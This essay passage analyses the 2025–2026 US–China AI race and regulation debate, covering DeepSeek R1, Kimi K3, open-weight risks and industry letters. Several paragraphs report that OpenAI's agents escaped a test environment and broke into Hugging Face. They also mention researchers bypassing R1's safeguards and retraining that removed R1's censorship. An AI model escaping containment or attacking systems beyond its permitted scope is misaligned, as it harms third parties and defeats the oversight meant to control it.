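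On the same day, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that some people would use DeepSeek as a "rationale for eliminating domestic oversight", which would make Big Tech more powerful (Wheeler, 2025). Rampell's essay made the argument Wheeler predicted, but DeepSeek did not start the deregulation. Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January, a week before the markets fell. DeepSeek gave the administration another reason to continue, and in July 2025 the administration called its national AI plan *Winning the Race*.

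A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Rampell could profit from light regulation and still be right that stricter rules would cause the United States to lose its lead. Many people who worry about China have no such investments, and Newton's remark gives no reason to doubt them.

### What would a Chinese lead cost?

Rampell wrote that whoever controls AI will control the answers to questions such as what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A hostile government could also subtly distort a model's answers, and people would struggle to notice because nobody can fully explain why a model gives one answer rather than another. He expected AI to become the "brain layer for everything", including weapons.

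Refusals like R1's are easier to find and fix than subtle distortion. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Weaker safety rules would do little about either problem. People will rely less on Chinese models if they have good alternatives at a similar price, so Rampell's concern is a better argument for cheap American models than for skipping safety tests.

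The military argument is more serious, since falling behind a hostile power in weapons could be disastrous. But it is less clear which safety rules were holding the American military back. While covering a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Platformer reported that essentially no federal laws governed military AI.

Amodei, by contrast, wanted a lead over China partly to make AI safer. In a ChinaTalk interview quoted by Transformer in February 2025, he said that the United States had to stay ahead of China while protecting against the dangers of its own AI systems. He hoped that export controls could create "a margin between us and China". He said that Western governments can make all their companies follow the same law, but no authority can bind both the United States and China.

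If an American lab is nine months ahead and spends three months on extra safety tests, it is still six months ahead when it finishes. With a two-month lead, it would have fallen behind. Amodei's argument is sound to that extent, but the lead makes AI safer only if companies use some of it for safety work. American labs also compete with each other, so a lab that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. That is a reason to have rules that apply to all American labs.

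In July 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, noted reports that the US government might seek up to 30 days to review models before their release. Amodei had estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. A 30-day review would therefore use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. The lab could train its next model while it waited, so the delays would not accumulate from one release to the next. A long pause in development would use up much more of the lead, so competition with China is a much better argument against a pause than against a review.

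### Had DeepSeek said nothing about safety?

The Hard Fork hosts also discussed people who worried that AI would become dangerous whichever country built it. According to the podcast, American labs at least had safety researchers, while DeepSeek had "not said anything about their approach to safety".

That was wrong, because DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, saw strong similarities between the commitments and the promises that leading AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year.

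However, a company can sign a commitment and do little about it. Amodei said a DeepSeek model was worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding information about biological weapons, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He runs a competitor, but outside security researchers also reported that all their attempts to get around R1's safeguards had succeeded. DeepSeek later published its own tests in the expanded R1 paper. It rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that adding a separate filter for risky conversations made it safer. People who download the weights do not automatically get that filter. The podcast was wrong about DeepSeek's public commitments, but its concern about the model was reasonable.

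### Models that nobody can recall

Roose told listeners that the spread of AI was harder to stop than the spread of nuclear weapons. Once people had downloaded R1's weights, for example, neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could get the copies back. The US government could stop American companies from offering the model, but people elsewhere would still have it.

Newton's colleague Ella Markianos wrote in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) that a company running a closed model can suspend an account used in a cyberattack or report it to the police, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. People can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, much as Perplexity removed R1's censorship.

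This partly supports the race framing, because if American rules apply only to American labs, attackers can use a Chinese model of similar ability. But winning the race would not solve the problem. If an American lab develops a dangerous capability first and a Chinese company publishes an equivalent model six months later, everyone then has it, and the lead has given people six months to prepare defenses. An agreement with China about what to publish might give them longer. American companies can create the same problem. When OpenAI released an open-weight model that could run on a laptop, the subtitle of Platformer's *OpenAI returns to open weights* included the question "Should we worry?"

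The largest models are at least harder to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even after compressing each one to four bits, or half a byte, a user would need this many of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold the model in memory:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

Renting the chips would cost about $36 to $54 an hour, at $2 to $3 per chip. K3 can't run on a laptop, but a small company or a criminal group could afford to run it on rented chips.

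An incident that same month gave opponents of restrictions some of their best evidence. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Newton wrote in Platformer that Hugging Face could not defend itself with the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, because the Trump administration had required those companies to limit their models' cyber capabilities before release. It used Chinese models instead. The safety rule had made it harder for an American company to defend itself, but the attack came from a closed American model, and Markianos noted that, as far as anyone knew, only closed models were breaking out in this way.

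### Kimi K3 and the July letters

Kimi K3 revived the argument that began with R1. Moonshot launched the model in mid-July and published its weights on 27 July. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, described it as the largest open-weight model so far. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max scored higher on one widely used index of model quality. But a joint American and British government analysis rated leading Chinese models' offensive cyber abilities as significantly behind, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*.

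Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using thousands of unauthorized accounts to copy Claude's reasoning and train their own models on it, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The White House then accused Moonshot of large-scale theft from American companies. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that if distillation (training on another model's outputs) from closed American models had contributed to K3, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree". He credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and model design.

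The dispute affects the argument that the United States must race China, because it is hard to claim both that China mostly copies and that it would race ahead if the United States paused. If Chinese labs make much of their progress by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States would risk less by being careful. If Lambert is right, an American slowdown would help China catch up.

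While the administration considered sanctions on Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, although it had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. Anthropic did not sign. It said it had never supported a ban on open-weight models, and that it wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

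Newton's test about investments applies to both sides of this dispute. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model, so it gains when more people can run them. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios wrote that their valuations depended on the best AI remaining scarce. Measures against Chinese labs would help keep it scarce. Someone quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) argued that the American labs would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they feared the competition. That argument ignores the possibility that they also fear misuse. Mandatory testing is harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors because it would apply to Anthropic's own models too, though a large company can afford the tests more easily than a small one.

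On 28 July, employees of AI labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the labs to coordinate the pace of development. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reported 1,324 signatures. Coordination would deal with part of the problem, because a lab could slow down without losing ground to an American rival that had agreed to do the same. It would not cover Moonshot or DeepSeek unless they joined.

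### Would China slow down?

By September 2026 the argument had become a common reply to calls for caution. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) wrote that he often heard people say America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too, and China won't.

People who reason this way already accept that the current pace is dangerous. Their conclusion depends heavily on the claim that China won't slow down. Thompson noticed that people in the AI industry often admitted they were not China experts before giving their views on this.

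The evidence on that claim is mixed. In early 2025 Amodei said that, as he understood it, Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation came to discuss AI safety. In July 2026 Xi Jinping encouraged openness in a speech, and many observers took this as an endorsement of open-weight models. But Webster points out that Xi also called for better measures against "loss of control", and that China already has unusually well-developed rules for AI services offered at home. Webster thinks Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights and has not yet decided how to balance openness with security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution questioned whether there was a race at all. On The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he said the two countries had very different goals for AI.

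Chinese engineers can feel the same pressure. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September that if he stopped working, other companies would build the same systems anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher can't speak for DeepSeek or China, but his post shows how American efforts to stay ahead can push Chinese researchers to move faster.

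In 2025, Amodei said that the US and China would race by default, but that really compelling evidence of danger might change that. On 12 September 2026, he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and for countries to cooperate on rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that the pace should be slower (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Jensen Huang did not, and his advice at a San Francisco conference days later was to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*). Huang sells the chips, while the other four run companies that already lead the field, and a general slowdown might help them keep that lead.

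### Newton on interested messengers

Newton became more careful about arguments based on motive as the warnings grew more serious. After the Hugging Face attack, some people on Bluesky told him that the story was marketing for OpenAI. He replied in his 28 July column that "follow the money" can feel smart but often leads to "delusional conspiracy theories". That is hard to reconcile with his remark about investors in 2025. He also described a new Nvidia-led alliance for open AI security tools as mostly a lobbying effort in the July column.

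The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate claims that other people can check from claims they can't. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, and the police were involved, so OpenAI's motives had little bearing on whether the attack happened. Nobody can yet check a prediction that China will win if the United States regulates AI, so it makes more sense to ask what the person making it stands to gain, and then look for evidence from people who stand to gain less.

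By this time Newton was much more worried about safety than he had been on the DeepSeek episode. He called the behavior of OpenAI's agents "a red alert moment for AI regulation". At the end of August, in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026), he noted that the United States regulated AI companies lightly, and his subtitle suggested that "maybe we should listen" to the industry's pleas for a slowdown. A week later, the subtitle of *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026) called the labs "lousy messengers" on safety but said it would be foolish to ignore them.

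Two days later, in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), he wrote that people could reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing and of trying to shape regulation for their own benefit. He still took their warnings seriously, and he was glad some members of Congress did too. He discussed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. It would also direct the US government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, which at least attempts to answer the objection about China. Newton doubted the bill would become law.

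When Casey Newton and Kevin Roose launched Machine Gods in October, they named the "Andreessen Horowitz wing of the Republican Party" as the loudest voice for spreading AI as fast as possible. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they thought the views of both this camp and the skeptics who dismiss AI's potential reflected self-interest. They promised to take warnings from AI lab employees seriously. Those employees also have interests, including shares in their companies, and Newton is engaged to someone who works at an AI lab.
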